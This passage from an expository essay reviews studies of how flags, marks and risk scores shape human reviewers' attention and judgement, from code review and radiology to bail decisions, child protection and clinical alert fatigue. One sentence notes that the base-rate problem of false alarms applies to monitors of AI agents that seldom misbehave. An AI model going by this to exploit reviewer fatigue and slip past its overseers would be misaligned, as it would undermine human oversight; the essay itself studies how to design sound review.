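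It is harder to say whether GPT-4's review made developers overlook problems they would otherwise have found. On average, it contained 42% of the planted problems. If developers had also found half of all the planted problems independently of GPT-4, the final reviews would have contained about 71% of them (1 − 0.58 × 0.50), but the median was 50%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the automated review biased the developers, who found hardly any planted problems beyond those it listed. But GPT-4 may have found the same easy problems that people find, in which case its review would have added little. The narrower spread of comments supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't rule out the other.

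The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds that a developer found a planted problem was almost exactly zero. However, each condition had only 24 reviews, and the standard error implies a 95% range from about half the odds to about double, so the experiment could have missed a real difference.

Neither kind of automated review saved time. Developers who started from an automated review took longer on average, although the difference was not statistically significant. They had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was correct.

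GPT-4 is now well out of date, and a current model would probably catch far more than 42% of the planted problems. Developers' responses to the complete list are a better guide to how they would treat such a model. They kept everything on the list and still added an average of 5.6 problems of their own, compared with 4.7 after GPT-4's review and 7.7 with no help. But the list included every planted problem, so the experiment can't show whether developers would notice a serious problem missing from an otherwise excellent review.

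### Marks that hold attention without narrowing it

Some marks give the reviewer a reason to look harder without suggesting that anything is wrong. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Labels attributed some passages to an AI tool and included the prompt. People had written all the code, and each passage had a label for only some participants, so any consistent difference in how participants read a passage should come from the label.

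Participants looked at complex passages for longer when the passages were labelled. The increase was about 5 seconds for a six-line passage that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. But the label did not change the length of the jumps their eyes made across the code, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness. Participants may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 of them said they had used. Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found more faults, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

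Twenty of the 32 participants said they had reviewed labelled and unlabelled code in the same way. Reviewers' own reports are evidently an unreliable measure of whether flags influence them.

In a small study of chest X-rays, marks appeared to widen the search. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 images twice, once with boxes that supposedly came from an AI system and once without. The boxes correctly marked the lesion in 96 of the 120 images that contained a nodule or mass. On those 96 images, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes, but they also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a similar result from a study of colon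 scans, in which marks drew radiologists to polyps sooner but the radiologists also spent more time on the scan.

Matsumoto and colleagues always showed the boxes in the first session and hid them in the second, so the radiologists may simply have read faster the second time. The main eye-movement analysis also leaves out the 24 lesions without boxes, which are the ones a narrower search would miss. However, the published percentages let us calculate how many lesions each radiologist found.

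| | 96 lesions with a box: found with boxes shown | Same lesions: found with boxes hidden | 24 lesions without a box: found with boxes shown | Same lesions: found with boxes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 80 | 67 | 17 | 14 |
| Radiologist 2 | 95 | 79 | 2 | 16 |
| Radiologist 3 | 82 | 61 | 13 | 11 |

All three radiologists found more of the boxed lesions when they could see the boxes. Two also found slightly more of the unboxed lesions in the session with boxes, but the second of the three found only 2 instead of 16. That radiologist gained 16 boxed lesions and lost 14 unboxed ones, which an average across the three would have hidden almost completely. The same radiologist followed the boxes, or their absence, on about 95% of all images, so deference to the supposed AI may explain the misses as well as where that person looked.

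Marks can make reviewers more accurate even when they narrow the search. Matsumoto and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of mammography by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support looked at lesions for longer, covered less of the breast, and made more accurate diagnoses. If the marks cover almost everything worth finding, readers lose little by looking less at unmarked areas.

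### Mammography aids, old and new

Marking images has had both very disappointing and very successful results in breast screening. Yeager, in the magazine Radiology Today, describes a 2011 study of older marking aids, based on 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 American women. The aids increased false alarms without raising the detection rate, and the invasive cancers that radiologists found were neither smaller nor at an earlier stage.

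False marks are a likely reason. Suppose an aid marks 90% of cancers and puts a false mark on every second image on average, roughly as many older systems did. A screening examination usually has four images. If 5 in every 1,000 women have cancer, the aid will produce about 2,000 false marks per 1,000 women and mark four or five cancers. A radiologist who takes every mark seriously will spend a lot of time on harmless tissue, but may miss cancers the aid has correctly marked after learning to ignore the marks.

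Gommers and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read every examination without it. False alarms were no more common with AI support.

The software in the trial gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. Every woman in the comparison group had two readers, so extra readers cannot explain the gain. The scores and marks most likely changed what the radiologists noticed or concluded, although a lighter workload may also have helped. The trial cannot separate the effect of the marks from that of the scores.

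Sensitivity can rise because radiologists detect more cancers at screening, even if they overlook as many as before. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are therefore a better sign of whether the marks made radiologists miss cancers elsewhere. These were 12% less common with AI support, though this could be due to chance. The trial gives no sign that the marks made radiologists overlook more cancers, but it does not show conclusively that they overlooked fewer.

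### Accuracy, time pressure and the order of work

Whether marks help depends first on how many of the problems they cover. Let q be the share of problems that the system marks. Let g be the increase in the reviewer's chance of finding a marked problem, and l the decrease in their chance of finding an unmarked one. Marks raise the total number of problems found only if

q·g > (1 − q)·l

For the second radiologist in the chest X-ray study, g was 16/96, or about 17 percentage points, and l was 14/24, or about 58 points. At those rates, the boxes would help only if they covered more than about 78% of the lesions. They covered 80%, so this radiologist found slightly more lesions with the boxes than without them. If they had covered 70%, the radiologist would have found fewer lesions with the boxes than without them.

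A better system raises q, but it may also raise l if reviewers respond to its accuracy by searching less. The formula also treats all problems as equally serious. In the helmet experiment, the arrows were perfectly accurate, but they never covered the most important target. An operator therefore needs to know which kinds of problem its system tends to miss, as well as how many.

Time pressure probably makes reviewers neglect unmarked places more, because they have to leave something out. Adamo and colleagues describe an experiment that gave radiologists up to 30 seconds for each chest X-ray. The radiologists spent less time on images with several abnormalities than on images with one, unlike those in an earlier study with no such limit. But they ran out of time on more than 80% of the images, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from choosing to stop.

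Reviewers also seem to want marks most when they have the least time to look elsewhere. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, tried two versions of an AI assistant with ten staff at the Swedish software company WirelessCar. One version presented a summary and possible problems at the start, while the other only answered questions. Participants generally preferred the first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. One worried that they would concentrate on the assistant's suggestions and miss something else. The study recorded opinions rather than problems found, so it cannot show whether this worry was justified.

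One remedy is for reviewers to search the case themselves before they see any marks. Tufano and colleagues recommend this for code, and one of the WirelessCar participants proposed it independently. It prevents the marks from shaping the first search, but it saves no time. Readers may also search less thoroughly when they know that marks will follow, a possibility that Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) raise in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*

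Searching before seeing the marks is also not enough if the marks are poor. The US Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to view an image unaided before using a detection aid, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. The older mammography aids were therefore meant to be used in the order that Tufano and colleagues recommend, but they still did not help radiologists find more cancers.

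## How a flag, or its absence, changes a reviewer's judgement

Two reviewers can read the same file, look at the same parts of it and still decide differently because only one of them knows that a detector flagged it. That reviewer may think the case is more likely to be bad because of the flag. Clearing the case may also feel riskier, because the reviewer would be blamed for a mistake. And when some cases are flagged, an unflagged case may look safer than it is. All three effects widen the gap between how reviewers judge flagged and unflagged cases, but they need different remedies.

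Much of the evidence concerns decisions that someone has to make whether or not the case is flagged, such as whether an insurer should cover an injury. In the formula that splits a flag's influence in two, r1 and r0 are then both 1, so the flag's whole effect is a judgement effect.

### What a flag is worth as evidence

A flag from a good detector is real evidence, and a reviewer who ignored it would be making a mistake. Bayes' rule gives the weight it deserves. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a case is bad divided by the chance that it is harmless:

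odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

The hypothetical screening system has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 16. A reviewer who puts the chance of fraud at 5% after reading the file (odds of 1 to 19) should raise it to about 46% (odds of 16 to 19) on learning of the flag.

A flag should change a reviewer's judgement only if it reflects something the reviewer doesn't already know. If a detector flags a claim because of two recent changes of address that the reviewer has already noticed, the flag adds no information, and a reviewer who becomes more suspicious because of it has counted the same evidence twice. A flag also can't help reviewers tell cases apart if every case in the queue has one. Reviewers need to know the detector's inputs and error rates to weigh flags properly, but even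 operators often don't know the error rates.

### An insurance alert in Chile

The Chilean non-profit insurer ACHS covers about 2.6 million workers for accidents at work. Physicians in its clinics decide whether a patient's condition is work-related, and if it is, ACHS pays for the treatment and lost wages. Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, studied a pop-up message that appeared when a physician entered a diagnosis that ACHS had rarely covered. According to the message, the diagnosis had "a high probability of being ineligible for coverage". The message contained nothing about the individual patient, and the physician could ignore it.

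ACHS introduced the alert in 25 of 82 clinics, chosen at random, in November 2019, and in the rest in February 2020. The researchers compared how decisions changed in the two groups, both for diagnoses that triggered the alert and for those that did not. Their main sample contained about 64,000 visits, all for diagnoses for which physicians had previously granted coverage between 5% and 90% of the time. Physicians granted coverage in 35% of these visits. A panel in each clinic, led by its head physician, checked the decisions the next day and reversed about 3%.

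| Change in clinics with the alert, relative to the others (percentage points) | Physician grants coverage | Panel reverses the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses with an alert | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| Diagnoses without an alert | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Difference | −3.9 | −1.9 |

The main estimate is the difference in the bottom row, a fall in coverage of 3.9 percentage points, or 11%. Comparing against the unflagged diagnoses as well is meant to remove the effect of anything else that changed in those clinics. The standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.4 to 7.4 points, so the alert probably made physicians stricter, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

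The fall in reversals suggests that many of the extra refusals were correct by the panel's standards. Before the alert, the panel overturned roughly one grant in eleven. If physicians had refused more claims at random, reversals would have fallen by only about 0.3 percentage points. They fell by 1.9, which means the panel would have overturned about half of the grants that the alert prevented. The panel knew about the pilot but not which cases had produced an alert, so it could not have deliberately favoured those cases.

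The panel would have upheld the other half of those grants. After its review, about 2 more patients in every 100 went without coverage because of the alert, and the study can't show whether they were entitled to coverage. The panel reversed refusals in only 0.3% of visits, so wrongful refusals would almost never have appeared in the data as errors.

Physicians with more experience at ACHS reacted more strongly to the alert, and each additional year there went with a further fall in coverage of about 1.6 points. Physicians who had been generous before the alert also reacted more strongly. If the alert had worked only as information, the least experienced physicians should have changed their decisions most, because they had the most to learn about ACHS's past practice. Alé-Chilet and colleagues take these results as a sign that the alert changed what physicians wanted to do as well as what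 they believed. The generous physicians may also have reacted more strongly because they had been making more mistakes, so that the same message corrected more of their decisions.

### Imaging alerts in Wisconsin

A larger trial tested an alert that gave doctors more information and put little pressure on them. Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, randomly assigned half of 3,511 providers at Aurora Health Care, a Wisconsin-based hospital and clinic network, to receive alerts about expensive scans such as CT and MRI. The software compared each order with the guidelines of the American College of Radiology. If the scan scored below "likely appropriate" and a better one existed, a window showed the rating, the alternatives and a link to the evidence. The provider could switch, cancel or go ahead, and going ahead was the default, according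 to J-PAL's *Clinical Decision Support for Radiology Imaging in the United States*.

Over a year, providers with the alert ordered an average of 1.1 fewer targeted scans than the control group, which averaged 17, a difference of about 6%. The total number of expensive scans stayed the same, which suggests that doctors mostly swapped one scan for another. CT scans accounted for four fifths of the reduction, and the effect did not fade during the year, according to MIT Sloan's *Clinical Decision Support software may hold the key to guiding providers* (2019).

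The alert therefore influenced decisions, but doctors still ordered the great majority of the scans it targeted. Even the 6% may overstate the improvement in care. The software assessed each order by the reason the doctor entered, so a doctor who knew the rules could avoid the alert by entering a different reason. The trial measured orders, and a fall in targeted orders does not prove that patients got more suitable scans.

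### The candidate at the top of the list

Software can also flag an item by placing it at the top of a list. When police search a database for a fingerprint from a crime scene, the software lists the most similar prints, closest first, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches. Itiel Dror and colleagues gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists of 15 prints as part of their normal casework, after changing the position of the matching print. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one (recounted in Stewart and Kukucka, 2025, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*). Some chose a wrong print near the top even though the right one was further down the list. The similarity scores attached to the matching prints had no detectable effect.

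In ordinary casework, the matching print is usually at the top of the list, so examiners have good reason to start there. But they make a mistake if they require less similarity to match the first print than the tenth. Some examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the list, which would prevent this mistake but also discard information that is usually right.

Stewart and Kukucka looked for a similar effect with faces. They showed 149 members of the public a picture of a robber and three candidates, none of whom was the robber. Each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score. Participants rated the candidate scored 98 as more similar to the robber (4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7) than those scored 90 (3.6) and 84 (3.2). Yet the 110 participants who picked someone chose the three about equally often (35%, 32% and 34%). The scores evidently affected how similar the faces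 looked, but not which one participants chose.

This experiment is weaker evidence than Dror's. The highest score always came first, so the effects of score and position can't be separated, and most participants did badly on an attention check. In a second task, participants most often picked the candidate whose file mentioned similar past crimes, so information that suggests guilt may affect decisions more than a number does.

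The best-known error of this kind followed the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2017) describes the case in its review of fingerprint analysis. Three FBI examiners attributed a print on a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and an independent examiner he had hired agreed. Police held Mayfield for two weeks before investigators identified another man. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* calls this the first error involving a computerised fingerprint search to become known worldwide.

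The official inquiry concluded that the examiners had noticed as many as ten unusual similarities and then "began to 'find'" others that were not there. Mayfield's print had led them to expect these features in the blurred one. The computer influenced the examiners, and AAAS reports that Mayfield's being a Muslim also improperly affected them. To reduce such errors, AAAS recommends that laboratories withhold information that an examiner doesn't need, and delay information that could bias the analysis if it came too early.

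### Who takes the blame

Even a reviewer who learns nothing from a flag may respond to it in self-defence. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, develops this idea for judges in Kentucky, who decide shortly after an arrest whether a defendant must post money to leave jail. Albright assumes that judges care about the damage to their reputation from visible mistakes. In slightly simplified notation, a judge requires money if

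d·D < m·M

Here d is the chance that a defendant who must post money stays in jail, and D is the judge's loss from that detention. If the judge requires no money, m is the chance that the defendant commits another offence or misses court, and M is the judge's loss from the resulting blame. With d = 0.5, D = 3, m = 0.2 and M = 10, the judge's expected loss is dD = 1.5 from requiring money and mM = 2 from leniency, so the judge requires money. If an official recommendation to be lenient reduces M to 7, because the judge can point to it if something goes wrong, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1.4. The judge then chooses leniency, with the same estimate of the risk as before.

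A change in Kentucky law made it possible to test this. Court officers already rated each defendant as low, moderate or high risk, and could mention the rating to the judge by telephone. From June 2011, the law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk, but the risk calculation stayed the same. If recommendations affect judges only by giving them information, this one should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level.

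Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, comparing the change in lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with that for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for the first group. However, the law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously used in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. It also increased them by about 15 percentage points among defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, about whom judges can have learned very little from the risk level.

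This is strong evidence that a recommendation influences decisions beyond the information it provides, but weaker evidence that it does so by reducing blame. Some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the law, since the legislature had made clear what it wanted. Judges who disagreed with the recommendation also had to give a reason, though a couple of words were enough.

Other research on judges supports the role of reputation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. The recommendations were presumably no more informative before an election than after it. The extra detentions had little effect on misconduct before trial, so they brought no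 obvious benefit. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) also describes judges as using risk scores to manage their legitimacy.

### From recommendations to bare flags

A bare flag recommends nothing, so operators could reply that Albright's argument doesn't apply to their systems. But a flag can shift blame without any advice attached. Suppose that a reviewer believes a claim has a chance p of being fraudulent. Let B be the blame for approving a fraud and W the blame for refusing an honest claim. The reviewer does better by refusing if p·B exceeds (1 − p)·W, which is the same as

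p > W / (W + B)

If a reviewer would be blamed equally for approving a fraud and for refusing an honest claim, they refuse claims that are more than 50% likely to be fraudulent. If a flag doubles the blame for approving a fraud, this threshold drops to 33%. If the absence of a flag halves that blame, the threshold rises to 67%. The reviewer would then refuse a claim they thought was 40% likely to be fraudulent if it had a flag and approve it if it didn't, even though their estimate was the same in both cases.

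Albright quotes a school therapist who felt this pressure from a label alone: "You have this thing telling you someone is high risk". Releasing that person would mean going against a warning that others could later find. Reviewers of benefit claims may face a similar imbalance. If they approve a fraudulent claim, others may later discover the fraud and trace it back to the flag, but if they refuse an honest claimant who then gives up, there is little trace of the error.

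The size of the Kentucky effect does not carry over to flag-only detectors, however. Judges there already had labels of low, moderate and high risk, and Albright measured what the recommendation added to them. If the labels had already given judges all the protection from blame they wanted, the recommendation would have made no difference. The study therefore shows that advice has an effect beyond that of a label, but not how much a label changes blame by itself. A state legislature also gives better protection from blame than software does, since a reviewer can blame a missing flag only if the employer accepts the excuse.

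A trial at Northwestern Medicine in Illinois came closer to testing the fear of leaving a record. Half of the 370 clinicians, who worked at 60 clinics, received alerts when they ordered tests that guidelines advise against for older patients. According to HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests* (2024), the alert for a prostate cancer test described the test's harms and warned that, without a justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record". Over 18 months, prostate cancer tests fell by 9%, and urine tests for infection in women fell by nearly 6%. The alerts about blood sugar tests worked less well.

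Accountability may have contributed to these reductions, but the alerts combined it with information about harms and what other doctors do. The reductions were also not much larger than the 6% in Wisconsin, where the alert contained no such warning, though the two trials targeted different tests.

Bare flags therefore plausibly influence reviewers through fear of blame. This effect should be strongest where the flag stays in the file, the reviewer's name is attached to the decision, and mistakes in one direction are easier to discover than mistakes in the other. Hiding the flag from reviewers, as DWP does, removes both this pressure and the information the flag provides.

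### When no flag looks like clearance

Research on warning systems distinguishes compliance, which is acting when an alert appears, from reliance, which is relaxing when none does. The psychologist Joachim Meyer introduced the distinction, and Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens developed it into a model in which false alarms mainly weaken compliance and missed events mainly weaken reliance. A reviewer can therefore be sceptical of flags and still trust their absence too much.

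Reviewers would be right to start with less suspicion of an unflagged claim. In the invented screening system, 1% of all claims are fraudulent, but only about 0.2% of unflagged claims are (200 of 94,250). Reviewers go wrong if they treat the missing flag as a reason to disregard evidence they see.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with the help of a computer that usually alerted them when a gauge required a response. The gauges were always accurate. When the computer failed to give an alert, students who had its help missed about 40% of the events, while those without it missed about 3% of the same events. Skitka and colleagues call these errors of omission. They also observed errors of commission, in which students followed a wrong instruction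 from the computer even though the gauges contradicted it.

The students were not professionals, and they were doing several tasks at once. A reviewer with a single file open may be less likely to overlook what it contains. But the experiment shows that people using an aid that is usually right can be worse at noticing what it misses than people who never had it.

The judgement effect combines both kinds of dependence. If s is the chance that a reviewer would impose a sanction in a world without the flagging system, then

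s1 − s0 = (s1 − s) + (s − s0)

The first term on the right measures compliance, the extra severity towards a flagged case. The second measures reliance, the extra leniency towards an unflagged one. Comparing flagged and unflagged cases gives only the total, and measuring the two parts separately requires a group of reviewers who don't have the system.

The Chilean study had such a group, in the clinics still waiting for the alert. Compared with physicians there, those who had the alert refused coverage 2.8 points more often for flagged diagnoses and 1.1 points less often for unflagged ones, adding up to the 3.9 points. On these estimates, more than a quarter of the effect came from leniency on unflagged diagnoses. But the 95% range for those diagnoses runs from a fall in coverage of about 2.6 points to a rise of about 4.8. Alé-Chilet and colleagues rightly report no significant effect on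 unflagged diagnoses, though the data are also compatible with a substantial one.

Reliance on the absence of a flag matters only if reviewers see unflagged cases, as they do on hospital wards, in breast screening and on Wikipedia, but seldom in fraud work. It can also distort quality checks. If an operator adds unflagged cases to the queue for comparison and reviewers can see which ones they are, they may clear them too easily, making the detector look better than it is.

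### Better decisions without obedience

A flag must influence decisions to be useful, and even a large influence may improve them. The strongest evidence of improvement comes from child protection in a large county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers decide each morning which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomised trial there with 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. For half of the families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. The score had no threshold, so it was not strictly a flag, but it played a similar part in the discussion. Teams did not have to use it, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

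Grimon and Mills followed the children through hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, a fall from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The share of children in the worst 1% of that index dropped from 1.5% to 0.6%, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

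Social workers achieved this without carrying out more investigations or investigating high-scoring children more often. Whether or not workers could see the score, it was almost unrelated to the chance that they would investigate a child. Instead, workers with access to the score became better at choosing which children to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than the equivalent children in the control group. Among the children they did investigate, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% to 11%. Counting how often workers agreed with the score would have wrongly suggested that it had no influence.

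The teams' notes point to a possible explanation. The software summarised the family's history with the authorities, nearly all of which workers could already look up, but it had no access to the new allegation. When teams could see the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often distinguished between past and present events. Grimon and Mills suggest that the summary freed workers to consider what had changed in the family. Almost all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes. The score may thus have improved judgement by redirecting workers' attention, rather than by persuading them that high-scoring children were in danger.

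The results are encouraging but not overwhelming. If the score had no effect, a difference in injuries at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and a difference in the combined index at least as large as the one found would occur about 5% of the time. Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injuries in an earlier version of the paper. Hospital visits are also an imperfect measure of maltreatment. But all six kinds of visit became less frequent, and children whose teams tried to see the score but could not because of a technical fault showed no improvement.

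A second trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found different benefits. It randomised access to a risk score across 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who had the score arranged more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Unlike the teams in Colorado, these supervisors moved towards the score. Fewer reports may mean less maltreatment, but part of the fall could be because children in foster care no longer live with the families that prompted the first report.

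Neither trial found that the score widened racial disparities. In Colorado, teams without it investigated low-scoring Black children much more often than other low-scoring children, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 of the children in that trial were Black, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

Ignoring a prediction can be as harmful as following it blindly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Based on Grimon and Mills's estimates, the Colorado teams probably did better than the software would have done alone, although the trial had no group in which the software decided. The teams had important evidence that the software lacked, the new allegation itself, and their training had taught them what the score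 left out.

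## False alarms, rare events and alert fatigue

The social workers in Colorado had one score to consider for each child, but other reviewers receive thousands of flags. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied primary care clinicians around New York City, who typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. At that volume, the share of flags that are right matters a great deal, and when bad cases are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Reviewers who keep finding nothing may stop responding to flags, or stop noticing the bad cases among them.

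### Precision when bad cases are rare

A detector's precision depends on the base rate as well as on its error rates:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are bad and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all cases that are harmless and flagged. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical screening system (sensitivity 80%, false positive rate 5%) at four base rates, including the original 1%.

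| Fraudulent claims per 100,000 | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 8 | about 5,000 | 0.16% |

With only ten fraudulent claims, the system still catches eight, but it also flags about 5,000 honest claimants. Staff have to check an average of 626 flags to find one fraud. At ten minutes per flag, that takes about 104 hours, which is far too long to spend finding a small overpayment but might be reasonable for finding a bomb in a suitcase.

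Overall accuracy hides this problem. The system classifies about 95% of the claims in the bottom row correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% correctly. Better sensitivity would hardly help, since catching all ten frauds would raise precision only from 0.16% to 0.20%. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.008%, or one false flag per 12,500 honest claims.

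Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the base-rate argument to software that detects break-ins to computer networks. His example is a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real, so missed intrusions have little effect on that share. But if there are 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that at that rate "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off".

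His figures and his prediction about the staff were assumptions, though he supported the prediction with some practical wisdom that burglars do best to defeat an alarm during the day, when guards are used to false alarms. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. The same calculation applies to AI monitors if the agents they watch seldom misbehave.

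### How clinicians respond to alerts

Medicine has much better data on how people respond, because prescribing software records whether a doctor follows a warning or dismisses it. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviews 44 studies of alerts about potentially dangerous drug combinations. It estimates an average override rate of 79.8%, with a 95% range from 73.0% to 86.7%. Rates in individual studies ran from 55.4% to 95.7%.

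An average like this doesn't show whether people respond less as alerts accumulate. Ancker and colleagues looked for that pattern in three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians, covering about 1.3 million reminders to do things like offer a vaccine or order a test. They tested two possible explanations, that too many alerts at once overload clinicians and that a particular alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it.

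The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance would fall to 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the clinician would accept slightly fewer reminders in total. This assumes that the extra reminders cause the fall. The study cannot prove that, because the clinicians it compared may have differed in other ways. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference to acceptance.

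Acceptance was also lower when more of the reminders were repeats. About a quarter of the reminders had already appeared to the same clinician for the same patient that year, and acceptance was 10% lower for each 5-percentage-point increase in this share. Clinicians who had dismissed the first reminder dismissed 88% of the repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. But clinicians may have dismissed repeats because they hadn't changed their minds about the advice, not because of alert fatigue.

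Ancker and colleagues found little sign that alerts lose their effect over time. Of six new reminders, only one, for flu vaccination in older patients, had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. Many of those patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. The imaging alert in Wisconsin also kept its effect for a year. However, doctors' response to alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks (Embi and Leonard, 2012, *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*). Doctors may have grown tired of the alerts or run out of patients willing to take part.

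### Why a high override rate does not prove fatigue

If 20 of 100 alerts are correct, a careful doctor who follows those 20 and dismisses the other 80 has an override rate of 80%. A doctor who dismisses 80 at random has the same override rate, but on average misses 16 of the 20 correct alerts and follows 16 wrong ones. To tell the two doctors apart, someone has to judge whether each response was appropriate.

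*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides, most of which judged whether the overrides were appropriate. In one, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77% of alerts about allergies and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. The researchers judged 92% of the allergy overrides to be appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones. Although the override rates were almost the same, doctors therefore wrongly dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

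Even the 69 wrong dismissals don't prove fatigue. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) argues that doctors with alert fatigue would override all kinds of alert at similar rates. In the study by Nanji and colleagues, the rates ranged from 24% to 85%, which suggests that doctors were misjudging particular kinds of alert rather than ignoring all of them. If so, a hospital might need to explain better why the kidney alerts matter, rather than cut the number of alerts.

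Override rates can also misstate what doctors did, because a doctor may close a warning and then lower the dose anyway. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) found three studies that counted both the buttons doctors clicked and the later changes in patients' records. In one, acceptance was 18% by clicks and 47% by records. Using records is more complete, but it also counts changes the doctor would have made without the alert.

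### Defining and measuring alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts after exposure to many of them. Researchers who use the term seldom say how they would recognise it. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews of clinical alerts and found only one with an operational definition, a test for whether fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which assumes that more alerts produce worse responses. Only three of the 22 reported how often overriding an alert was appropriate.

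To detect alert fatigue, Ray and colleagues propose looking for a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a seasonal rise in workload. This is a clear improvement on the override rate, because a doctor who correctly dismisses bad alerts would not count as fatigued. They describe the proposal as hypothetical, and nobody has yet shown that it can distinguish fatigue from other causes.

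The baseline has to come from early in the system's life. If an organisation starts measuring after its staff have ignored alerts for ten years, it will find no fall in their response rate because the rate is already at its lowest.

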